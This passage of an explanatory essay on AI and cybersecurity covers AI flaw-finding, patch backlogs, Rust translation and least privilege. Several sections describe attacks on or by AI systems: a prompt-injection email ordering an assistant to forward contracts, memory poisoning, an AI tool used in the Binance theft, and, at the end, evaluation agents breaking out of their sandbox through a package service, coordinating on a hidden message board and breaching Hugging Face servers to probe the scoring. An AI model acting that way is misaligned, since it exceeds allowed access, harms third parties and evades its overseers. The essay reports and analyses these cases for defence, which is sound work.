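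A finite number of flaws is not quite enough, because programs keep changing. If programmers add *a* new flaws between one search and the next, and each search finds and fixes a fraction *x* of all the flaws present, the number left after each search settles at

a × (1 − x) ÷ x

If a program starts with 1,000 flaws and each search fixes half of those present, about one flaw is left after ten searches, provided new code adds none. If new code adds 20 flaws before each search, about 21 are left after ten, and further searches barely reduce that number. Repairs can therefore finish only if developers also stop adding flaws, by writing new code in safer languages or by searching it before release.

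Mozilla plans to have AI check each change to Firefox as it comes in, which would keep *a* low. It also warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs might then grow more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

### What AI found in old code

The best-known finds are in software that experts had examined for decades. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD, as the sender, keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but didn't check the start, which was normally harmless. But if an attacker reported a start about two billion bytes away, the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD treated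 that start as both before the gap and after all the data received so far. It deleted the only gap on the list, tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crashed.

The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, also came from a number that was too large. A video frame consists of slices, and FFmpeg records which slice each small block of pixels belongs to. It used 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker could make a frame with 65,536, so that one slice had the reserved number. FFmpeg then treated a nonexistent block as real and wrote outside its memory. Testers had fed FFmpeg millions of random videos without triggering this flaw.

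These examples are better evidence of how thoroughly Mythos Preview searches than of how much danger users were in. The OpenBSD flaw only lets an attacker crash a machine, and Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. The searches were cheap. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

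Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 bugs for a single release, Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. Some of the bugs Mozilla has published were 15 and 20 years old.

The logs also contained many failed attempts by the AI to escape Firefox's sandbox by one method that human researchers had used before. The attempts failed because Mozilla had changed the design to block the whole method, instead of fixing each case separately.

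### Whether the flaws are running out

Searches were still finding many flaws in Firefox in the autumn, which suggests that the supply was not nearly exhausted. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that the release of 27 October fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high-severity. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of GPT-6 Astra, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox.

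The figures of 180 and 108 can't be compared to measure progress, because the first counts only what Mythos Preview found and the second counts everything in the release. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, add that Mozilla has released new versions more often since September and now publishes a separate notice for each memory flaw it finds internally. They warn that such counts are not a reliable measure of security.

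Results from the Linux kernel are less encouraging about how soon repairs could be finished. In a single run described in OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, the company's AI pipeline confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take control of a machine, and wrote a patch for each. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had exploited 166 flaws with the same tools. A defender relying on that model would have dealt with at most 18% as many flaws as the newer one could exploit. Part of the increase may come from greater skill at exploiting flaws rather than at finding them.

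According to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026), people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws OpenAI found. If OpenAI's finds were a random sample of all such flaws in the kernel, the public had found about a third of the total. The real share is probably lower, because OpenAI and the public would both tend to find the obvious flaws, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

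The number of flaws may be finite, but one generation of models does not come close to finding them all in a program as large as Linux.

### From a finding to a fix

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start with its Mythos Preview model. About 50 partners searched their own software, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the scan had found 23,019 possible flaws in the open-source code, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were in fact high or critical. If the same rate holds for the rest, the scan found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

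Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Reviewers first had to reproduce each flaw and write a report. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which suggests that the main obstacle was coordinating with overloaded volunteers rather than writing the patches.

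In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic had not released enough detail for outsiders to check its data.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger after nearly five months, when only 202 of its 26,153 findings, or 0.8%, were listed as fixed. This percentage understates the maintainers' repair rate, since most of the findings had never reached them. They had fixed about 9% of the roughly 2,300 reports that had reached them and that Anthropic had not withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity, whose employer sells vulnerability data, could not reconcile the two totals.

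Even if maintainers made 421 fixes every five months and fixed only serious flaws, they would need almost four years to fix 3,900. But the backlog may be less dangerous than it sounds, because Claude rated 91.5% of the findings in Garrity's comparison as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

Better models can write more of the patches, as happened in OpenAI's run on Linux, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept them. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check every finding by hand, because even the best models produce many false positives. CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports that some programmes that pay for bug reports have closed because they received too many, including one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

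Firefox was able to fix 423 bugs in a month because over 100 people contributed code. Few open-source projects have anything like that many.

### From a fix to the machines that need it

A patch protects only the users who install it. Attackers can also study the patch to work out what flaw it fixes. In open-source projects, they can often do this before users get the update, because developers publish the new code before they release the updated program.

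Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. From these fixes, the model built attacks that could read files on a Firefox user's computer as soon as the user opened a web page. It succeeded against six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) reports that each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, and that a similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

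The published fixes alone were not enough for an attack, because the model also had to escape the browser's sandbox. It did so each time by rediscovering the same unpublished flaw. A defender running the same model would probably have found that flaw too, which is a hopeful sign for find-and-fix. But Mozilla had been searching Firefox with leading models for months and fixed the flaw only after the researchers reported it.

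Most organisations take much longer than 48 hours to install a fix. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, which covers more than 13,000 organisations, gives a median of 43 days to patch, up from 32 the year before. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US agency CISA lists as known to have been exploited, down from 38%. Censys' *You Can't Out-Patch AI. You Can Out-Reduce It* cites both the 43 days and the 26%, and CyberScoop quotes the report's own wording for the 43 days. Censys sells tools for finding exposed systems.

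Organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of these flaws, so the 43 days presumably covers only the repairs they finished, and the typical flaw stays open longer. The records came from the security company Qualys, which contributed more than a billion, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Organisations without such a scanning service probably do worse.

Security Point Break (2026) reports from the same study that organisations fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws (one flaw on one machine) in 2025, about 30% more than the year before. But the number of instances rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. Using AI to search for flaws will add to the number, at least for a few years, because every flaw found in existing software becomes another patch to install.

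If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit from a patch, an organisation that takes 43 days to install the patch is exposed for 41 days. Cutting the delay to three weeks still leaves 19 days. Patching within hours, as the NCSC advises, would close the gap, but very few organisations can do this for everything they own. They can come closest on browsers and phones, which update themselves.

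### Equipment that nobody updates

Some equipment never gets a patch. The manufacturer may have gone out of business or stopped supporting the model, the device may have no way to receive updates, or a factory operator may be unwilling to stop a working machine. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, April 2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that defenders should treat systems differently depending on how easily they can patch them and how easily they can verify a suspected flaw.

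| System | Main difficulty | What Schneier and Raghavan recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Phones, browsers and major internet services | The volume of flaws | Test constantly with AI and patch continuously |
| Household devices and industrial equipment | Patching is slow or impossible | Put them behind a restrictive firewall that is itself kept up to date |
| Large systems of interacting cloud services | Real flaws are hard to tell from false alarms | Give each component only the access it needs, and make its actions traceable |

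They expect defenders to gain the advantage after perhaps a few years of constant attacks, "especially in systems that are easy to patch and verify". The last two rows support structural reduction. If nobody can repair a thermostat's software, the owner can still use a firewall to stop strangers from connecting to it. The thermostat's safety then depends on the firewall, and Mandiant's cases of intruders hiding on firewalls suggest that owners should monitor it as well as update it.

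### Whether old code is still safer

Google reported in 2024 that flaws in old code thin out with age, because people keep finding and fixing them. If code starts with a density of d₀ flaws per million lines and a flaw survives for an average of L years, the density after *t* years is

d(t) = d₀ × e^(−t/L)

Google estimated that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. These figures correspond to average vulnerability lifetimes of 4.1 and 2.5 years, respectively. Google concluded that a company should write new code in a memory-safe language and mostly leave old code alone. Android did this, and its memory flaws fell sharply even though much of the old C and C++ stayed in use.

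But the estimate covers only flaws that people found, and AI has begun to find some that nobody could. These include the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and a remotely exploitable one described in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. Carlini, who found the Linux flaw with Anthropic's coding agent, said he had never found a flaw of that kind before and now had several.

Suppose a program starts with 100 flaws, 80 that people can find and 20 that only AI can. If the flaws that people can find last 2.5 years on average, about 1.5 of them remain after ten years, along with all 20 of the others. The program then has about 21.5 flaws and is 4.7 times safer than when it was new. Anyone counting only the flaws that people can find would conclude that it is 55 times safer.

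In this example Google's finding still holds, but more weakly, and the real effect could be larger or smaller. A few famous old flaws aren't enough to determine its size, because they don't show how many flaws there are per line of code. It would be more useful to run the same AI search on code of different ages and compare the number of flaws per line.

FFmpeg also shows that the age of a line of code can be a misleading guide to how long it has been vulnerable. The choice of 65,535 dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it.

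Google's advice still makes sense, except that companies should search old code with AI before deciding to leave it alone. They can no longer assume that years of use have made it safe. If they fix what they find, the old code should again be much safer than new code, at least until a better model comes along. Searching and fixing the old code would take much less work than rewriting all of it.

### Translating C into Rust

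Rewriting software in a memory-safe language such as Rust would remove memory flaws without anyone having to find them. Mozilla helped create Rust and uses it in Firefox, but says it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++, particularly since Rust prevents only certain kinds of flaw. AI could make rewriting more practical by translating the code.

DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust), started in 2024, aims to produce Rust of the quality that a skilled programmer would write. This is much harder than producing Rust that runs. A simple translator can turn each C instruction into its Rust equivalent, but it has to put most of the result in `unsafe` blocks, so the translated program has nearly the same memory flaws as the original.

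To translate C into safe Rust, the translator has to work out which part of the program owns each block of memory and when the program should release it. C programmers keep this information in their heads or in comments. A language model can often infer it from how the code uses the memory, and the Rust compiler will reject many of the model's mistakes. The share of code left in `unsafe` blocks is therefore a better measure of a translation's value than the number of lines translated. That share is about 4% in Android's Rust code, which was written by people.

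The new program also has to do the same thing as the old one. Developers can run the old program's tests on both versions, or send both the same random inputs and compare the outputs. If the versions differ on one input in a million, a million random tests have a 63% chance of revealing a difference. But random testing almost never reaches some inputs. Millions of random videos included no frame with 65,536 slices, so they would also have missed a translation error that appeared only in such a frame.

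Sometimes the Rust version should behave differently from the C original. In the earlier example of a 64-byte block, the C program answers the second request with 16 bytes that belong to something else, while a safe Rust version stops. An automatic comparison would report this as an error, so someone has to decide which differences are repairs. Now that AI can write long proofs, proof could replace much of the testing. But a proof that the two versions behave identically would fail wherever the translation had fixed a flaw, so developers would have to prove that they agree except where the old version breaks the rules of C.

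A translation can also introduce new errors of logic, in code that had lost most of its old ones over the years.

In its 2025 proposal The Great Refactor, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, asked for $100 million to secure 100 million lines of important open-source code by 2030, or $1 per line, mainly by having AI translate it into Rust. At this price, the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines would cost $40 million, compared with $1.2 million for OpenAI's search, or about 3 cents per line.

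By this estimate, searching is about 33 times cheaper, but it has to be repeated as models improve and the code changes. At four searches a year, the total costs would be equal after a little over eight years. The comparison leaves out the cost of human review of the patches or the translation, which may exceed the cost of computing. The price per line is also a budget rather than a measured cost, and better models should reduce it.

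Developers could use both methods in the same program, translating the parts that read files and messages from strangers, where a memory flaw is most useful to an attacker, and searching the rest for flaws.

### What fits into weeks, months and years

Companies that only use software can do little about its code, but they can quickly change who can reach it. Censys recommends exposing nothing to the internet without a strong reason. If a service must stay reachable, a company can put a login in front of it so that strangers' requests never reach it. A stricter version puts the service behind a firewall that refuses all connections until an employee logs in elsewhere, then accepts connections from that employee's internet address for a limited time. This works even for old equipment that nobody can patch, since an attacker can't exploit a flaw in a service they can't reach.

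| Time | What a company can do | What may hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Close unneeded services, put logins in front of the rest, block connections between laptops, and separate the oldest machines from the others | Nobody knows about every exposed machine |
| Months | Divide the whole network, automate patching, and search its own code with AI | Old programs depend on connections that nobody has documented |
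| Years | Replace equipment that cannot be updated, and translate or rewrite software | Cost, testing and the need to keep services running |

The first obstacle in the table can be large. Censys estimates that many organisations are unaware of up to 80% of what they expose to the internet. Censys sells a solution to this problem, which may bias its estimate, but Equifax's forgotten web application was an example of the problem.

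A modest measure that takes effect next month can prevent more breaches than a much stronger one that takes three years. Suppose a company expects a 2% chance of a breach each month. Closing exposed services takes one month and halves the risk. Rewriting the software takes three years and removes 90% of whatever risk is left, which is an optimistic assumption. The table gives the expected number of breaches.

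| Measure | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Close exposed services | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| Rewrite the software | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Closing exposed services is the better option over five years, but rewriting the software is better over ten. If AI attackers make the next two or three years unusually dangerous, as Schneier and Raghavan expect, the case for closing services is stronger, because the rewrite would be finished after the most dangerous period. A company that does both should still start the rewrite now, since waiting a year would add about 0.11 expected breaches even with the exposed services closed.

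## Attacks through access that has to stay open

A login page keeps strangers out, but it lets in anyone with the right password. An attacker who uses access that staff, customers or AI assistants need does not have to break through any barrier, so safer code and stronger isolation do little to stop them.

### What a stolen login is worth

Defenders can't remove access that people need, but they can give each account only the rights its work requires, a practice called least privilege. Suppose a law firm has 200 lawyers and 10,000 client files. If every lawyer can open every file, one stolen password exposes all 10,000. If each lawyer can open only their own cases, a stolen password exposes about 50, and an intruder who wants more has to steal more logins and risk being noticed each time. A stolen administrator account that can change the permissions still exposes all 10,000, so the firm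 should have few such accounts and protect them separately.

Defenders can also make logins harder to steal. A one-time code sent to a phone is weak protection, because a fake login page can collect the code and pass it to the real site within seconds. A passkey or hardware security key prevents this by using a secret that never leaves the device to sign a message that includes the address of the site requesting the login. On a fake site, the signature contains the wrong address, so the real site rejects it. Attackers can still get in if the company allows a weaker way to log in, such as a text message for people who have lost their key. Malware on the employee's own computer can also wait for the employee to log in and then use the open session.

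Programs usually log in with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. A developer may leave one in a file and forget it. Exposed credentials helped several AI models reach real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Anyone who finds a token can use it until it expires, so if it lasts an hour instead of a year, most thieves will find it too late. Short lifetimes help much less against an intruder who stays on the machine and can take each new token as it arrives.

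These measures can't distinguish a lawyer from a thief using the lawyer's account to read the lawyer's own 50 files. Only detection can do that, for example by flagging that someone opened all 50 files in three minutes at night. A patient thief who reads five a day during office hours may escape detection, but the firm will have lost only those 50 files.

### An email that gives orders

AI assistants have the same problem, and with them the two defences are easy to compare. Suppose a manager asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. The assistant can read her email, open her files and send messages. A stranger has sent her an email that instructs the assistant to forward the file of supplier contracts to an outside address. The language model receives both requests as parts of one text, and it may act on both.

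This is prompt injection, and every step uses access that the manager deliberately gave the assistant. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviews 116 papers and argues that harm to agents often comes from a combination of permitted actions that are each harmless alone. Chu traces every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion". In the manager's case, the stranger's text gets the authority that should belong only to the manager.

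One defence is a classifier, a second model that reads each email before the assistant does and withholds any that seem to contain instructions for an AI. It is easy to add, and the assistant keeps all its abilities. But as Majumdar and Chavan (2026) point out in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, blocking one malicious prompt may leave its paraphrases working. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a detection-style defence can usually get past it.

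A classifier also has trouble with legitimate email. A colleague might write "please forward the contracts to Anna", which is nearly what the stranger wrote. The wording alone doesn't show who is entitled to ask.

The structural alternative is to prevent untrusted text from choosing actions, which applies least privilege to each task as well as to each account. Before the assistant opens any email, software decides from the manager's request alone which tools the job needs. A summary needs only reading and display, so the software switches off sending until the job is done. The stranger's email may still fool the model into trying to forward the contracts, but the model has no tool for sending them. No amount of rewording the email would change that, so by the earlier test this design is a barrier and the classifier is friction.

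If the manager asks the assistant to tell Anna that she will come on Tuesday, the assistant has to be able to send email. The software can then take the recipient from the manager's own words and block attachments, so a hostile email could at worst alter the wording of the reply.

This design doesn't fit jobs in which the email has to choose the action, such as "do whatever Anna asks in her email". The software must then refuse the job or ask the manager to confirm each step, and people soon approve most such requests. The design also protects only the assistant's actions, not the accuracy of its reports. If a stranger writes that a supplier's bank account has changed, the assistant will include this in its summary, and the manager may herself pay the thief.

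| Email | Classifier | Actions limited by the manager's request |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's order to forward a file, in familiar wording | Probably blocks it | The assistant cannot send the file |
| The same order in new wording | May miss it | The assistant cannot send the file |
| A colleague's honest request for the file | May block it by mistake | The assistant reports it and the manager decides |
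| A stranger's false bank details | Probably misses them | The false details reach the manager |

For an assistant that only summarises, limiting the actions it can take is clearly better. A classifier is more useful for open-ended jobs, where the alternative is relying on a tired person to approve actions.

Assistants with a memory are harder to protect. An assistant may save the stranger's sentence in its notes, and weeks later the note may look like one of the manager's own instructions. According to Chu, an attack called MINJA planted false memories only by sending an agent queries, and succeeded 98.2% of the time. To keep the structural guarantee, the software would have to record where every note came from and permanently treat notes that came from the stranger as untrusted. A monitoring system would have to connect two events weeks apart. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which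 covers work up to April 2026, tested attacks that build up across sessions, so there is little basis for saying which defence works better against them.

Chu also offers a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent, such as its memory, cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. But many attacks cross layers, and the theorem doesn't rule out detecting those. The contracts, for example, have to leave by email, so a check on outgoing attachments could catch them however the order reached the agent.

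### When finding and repairing failures is enough

A classifier's owner can update it by training it on each new attack. Majumdar and Chavan cite a proof that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every attack on an AI system, then ask what happens if the defender keeps testing and repairing.

For a fixed list of N possible attacks, they prove that the defender will eventually stop all of them on three conditions. Each round of testing must have at least some minimum chance, ε, of finding any given attack that still works. The defender must repair whatever the tests find. And later updates must not undo earlier repairs. Then

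P(some attack still works after t rounds) ≤ N × (1 − ε)ᵗ

With 1,000 attacks and an ε of 5%, the chance that any attack still works is below 1% after 225 rounds.

The formula understates how hard large problems are if ε is held at 5%. Under that assumption, doubling the number of attacks adds only 14 rounds. But with a million working attacks, a 5% chance of finding each one means finding 50,000 per round on average. A team that can find only ten per round has a far smaller ε, and there are vastly more than a million ways to word a hostile email.

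The task is more achievable when each repair stops a whole family of attacks. Suppose testers try one of the 1,000 attacks at random in each round. By Majumdar and Chavan's formula, repairing the attacks one at a time takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to 100 families of ten, and each repair stops a whole family, the average falls to about 519 rounds. Switching off the sending tool is an extreme case, since that one repair stops every wording of the forwarding order.

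The requirement that repairs last is also hard to meet, because further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Majumdar and Chavan therefore recommend keeping every past attack as a test and running them all after each update. They also include harmless messages that the filter must let through, because otherwise a filter could pass the tests by blocking everything.

If the list of attacks keeps growing, for example because the assistant accepts longer documents, the guarantee becomes much weaker. The defender eventually stops each attack, but at any moment another may still work. An attacker needs only one, so the defender can only hope to make searching for it unprofitable.

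Majumdar and Chavan study this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. The defender moves first and pays for two things: a rate *m* of finding and fixing a flaw before anyone exploits it, and a rate *μ* of repairing the system after a break-in. The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort, *a*, to spend searching for the flaw. Whoever finds it first wins the race, and a successful attacker profits until the defender repairs the system. The attacker's expected profit is

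(v ÷ μ) × ra ÷ (ra + m) − ca

where *v* is the gain per hour of access, *r* is how quickly a unit of effort finds flaws, and *c* is what that unit costs. The first bit of effort brings the best return, roughly vr ÷ (mμ) per unit. If even that is no more than *c*, the attacker does best by not attacking at all, so the condition for deterrence is

m × μ ≥ vr ÷ c

In the paper's illustrative units, *v* is 4 and *r* and *c* are both 1, so the product of the defender's two rates must be at least 4. The table shows the result for four defenders, and its last column is an average over all opportunities to attack.

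| Discovery rate *m* | Repair rate *μ* | Chance of a break-in | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling either rate reduces the chance of a break-in by the same amount, because faster repair leaves the attacker less to gain. But faster repair also shortens the break-ins that still happen.

AI lowers *c*. If attacks cost a tenth as much, the product has to reach 40 instead of 4. The defender in the last row, who previously deterred the attacker, now faces a 68% chance of a break-in and would have to make both rates about 3.2 times as high to deter the attacker again. That may cost more than it saves. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical experiments, with attacks at an eighth of their usual cost, the best policy was to invest nothing extra in discovery and repair break-ins 2.4 times as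 fast. The defender's total cost, including losses, was 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender who could invest only in discovery.

The model's apparent support for detection and response depends on the assumption that losses grow steadily for as long as the attacker has access. That is roughly true of a spy reading a company's email, but it poorly describes a thief who needs access for only a few minutes.

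### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The money came from hot wallets, which an exchange keeps online to pay out customers' withdrawals. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys. The thieves had instead used Binance's own systems to send the money.

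*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the company's later account. In June, an engineer who worked on the wallet systems clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a fake version of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. But the attackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did, and Binance couldn't undo that.

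In September, a fake project director approached a second engineer through a genuine job site. At the end of the second interview, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment onto his work computer. It installed malware that the security software did not detect. On 20 October the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them move from that computer to the first engineer's new one and to a third engineer's. On the first engineer's computer they found a token that let its holder deploy containers. Nine days later they used the token from the third engineer's computer to start a container of their own, which set off the transfers.

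Several defences could have interrupted this sequence, though nobody can be sure that any of them would have stopped a patient attacker.

| Step | Structural measure | Detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Homebrew, June | Allow only approved software | Worked: Binance replaced the machine and the credentials |
| Fake coding assignment, September | Run strangers' code on a disposable machine | Security software missed it |
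| Spread through the AI tool, 20 October | Give the tool no power over other engineers' computers | Flag unusual use of the tool |
| Use of the stolen token, 29 October | Require a second person to approve changes to wallet systems | Flag one engineer's token on another's computer |
| Transfers, 29 October | Cap what the wallets can send | Stop unusual transfers automatically |

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, favours the structural measure in the second row. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that nobody can reliably recognise a fake coding interview, because real ones also ask people to download and run unfamiliar code. He says a disposable virtual machine "removes the entire attack, whether or not you noticed anything was wrong". His company sells a detection product, so he has no commercial reason to play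 down detection. His claim is a little too strong, since a virtual machine connected to the company's network could still give an attacker a foothold. A disposable machine also wouldn't have helped in June, when the engineer was installing a tool he meant to keep.

Approved-software lists would have covered both cases, but they are hardest to impose on developers because their job involves running new code. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without getting in the way of work.

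Shortening the deployment token's life would probably have helped less than it seems, because the attackers controlled the first engineer's computer and could have waited for the next token. Requiring a second person's approval would have hindered them more, since they would also have had to fool or impersonate that person.

Binance told Muncaster that it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks during the year. If this attack was the only one that got through, Binance stopped about 98% of them and still lost $6.3 billion.

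Segal also points to a problem with relying on employees to report attacks. An employee who reports a coding assignment as possibly malicious has to admit to using a company laptop to interview for another job. He told The Jerusalem Post that companies should promise in advance not to punish people who report this. The promise would cost almost nothing and might lead to attacks being detected days sooner.

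The attackers had reached the wallet engineers' computers by 20 October but did not take the money until 29 October, so even a slow investigation could have stopped them during those nine days. Once the transfers began, no team of people could have investigated an alert in time. In the four minutes between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, the attackers moved 233 million XRP out of five wallets and large amounts of two other cryptocurrencies out of others.

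A fast response could still have saved some of the rest. According to *Binance Hack*, on the small cryptocurrency site Onchain Diary, the last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first. The thieves had used an Ethereum feature to give their own program partial control of one wallet. The wallet required several parties to sign together, so that a thief with one key could not empty it. This also meant that Binance could not cancel the thieves' control with one key, and its staff had to devise a procedure on the spot. They finished at 00:10. The signing requirement, a structural protection, had slowed the response, and the company could have discovered this problem by rehearsing.

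A cap on transfers would have limited the loss without anyone having to notice the theft, but the right level is hard to set. On 1 November, when worried customers were withdrawing their money, Binance paid out $4.6 billion in nine and a half hours, or about $490 million an hour. A cap of $500 million an hour would have let those customers withdraw, but it would also have let thieves take about $2 billion in four hours. A lower cap that two people could raise on busy days would be safer. The service that signs transfers would have to enforce the cap, since attackers who can start their own containers could leave out any check that runs in them.

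Binance has since rebuilt the wallet system, the AI tool and its access controls, and has expanded its AI-based monitoring. Bulusu (2026) reported in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* that by 24 November Binance had also hired Mandiant and two other companies to review its security.

Segal considers the AI tool the only new element in the attack and says none of the other steps needed AI. Onchain Diary notes that Binance's report does not explain how the attackers used the tool. They may have used the second engineer's login to a tool that had too much power over other people's computers, in which case the remedy is least privilege. Or they may have planted text that the tool followed as instructions when a colleague used it. In that case, narrower account permissions would have helped less, and Binance would need to stop untrusted text from controlling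 what the tool does.

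## Containing a misaligned agent

The Binance thieves worked for months to get onto engineers' computers, but an AI agent that a developer runs on its own machines is inside from the start. If the agent pursues its task by means that the developer did not intend and would not permit, it is misaligned, and the developer has to protect its own systems and other people's from it.

### An intruder on the defender's own hardware

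Containing a misaligned agent is in some ways easier than stopping an outside attacker, because the developer controls everything around the agent and can switch it off. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and the developer can read it while the agent works. If the agent misbehaves, the developer can later rerun it from any point in the record with one detail changed to find out why.

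But an agent needs tools to be useful, and it can misuse each one. A coding agent, for example, is not much help if it cannot run programs or install software. A developer may also run thousands of agents at once, and if they find a way to communicate, they can share whatever one of them discovers. Alarms are also harder to interpret. When a developer is testing how well a model can hack, an agent attacking a computer appears to be doing its assigned task.

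### From a package service to Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report describes a containment failure in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a secret string called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out the safeguards it includes in customers' versions. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted in its research network and that could reach the internet.

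The trouble started earlier, in training. On 8 May an agent that needed files from Google Drive for a spreadsheet task tried and failed to make the package service fetch them. Four days later another agent left a note in the service, asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May agents could use the service to contact outside websites. Around the same time, an OpenAI team observed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

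On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the alert to the evaluation and its message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents kept control of the service until late on 4 July, when the volume of their activity crashed it.

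Responders found the compromise through an alert on 5 July and took the service offline the same day. Over 5 and 6 July they rebuilt it, removed the login the sandboxes had shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted what agents could request. Security evaluations resumed on 7 July.

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt service. By that afternoon they had made a new message board, writing their messages as folder names. On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The credentials were for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early the next morning an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its passwords. That afternoon agents began running commands on the servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one compromised server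 to administrator-level access on several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' records with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

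OpenAI first said that the models attacked to get the test's answers. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents had already found a way to calculate the flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

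Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert, this time about unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems, prompted an investigation. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

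### The exit that OpenAI had left open

Advocates of removing attack surface can point out that OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent when it tried to connect to the internet directly on 9 July. The agent got out through the package service, which the sandboxes were supposed to use. Like the Cloud Security Alliance, Horatau (2026) blames the shared service in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, and treats it as an ordinary design failure.

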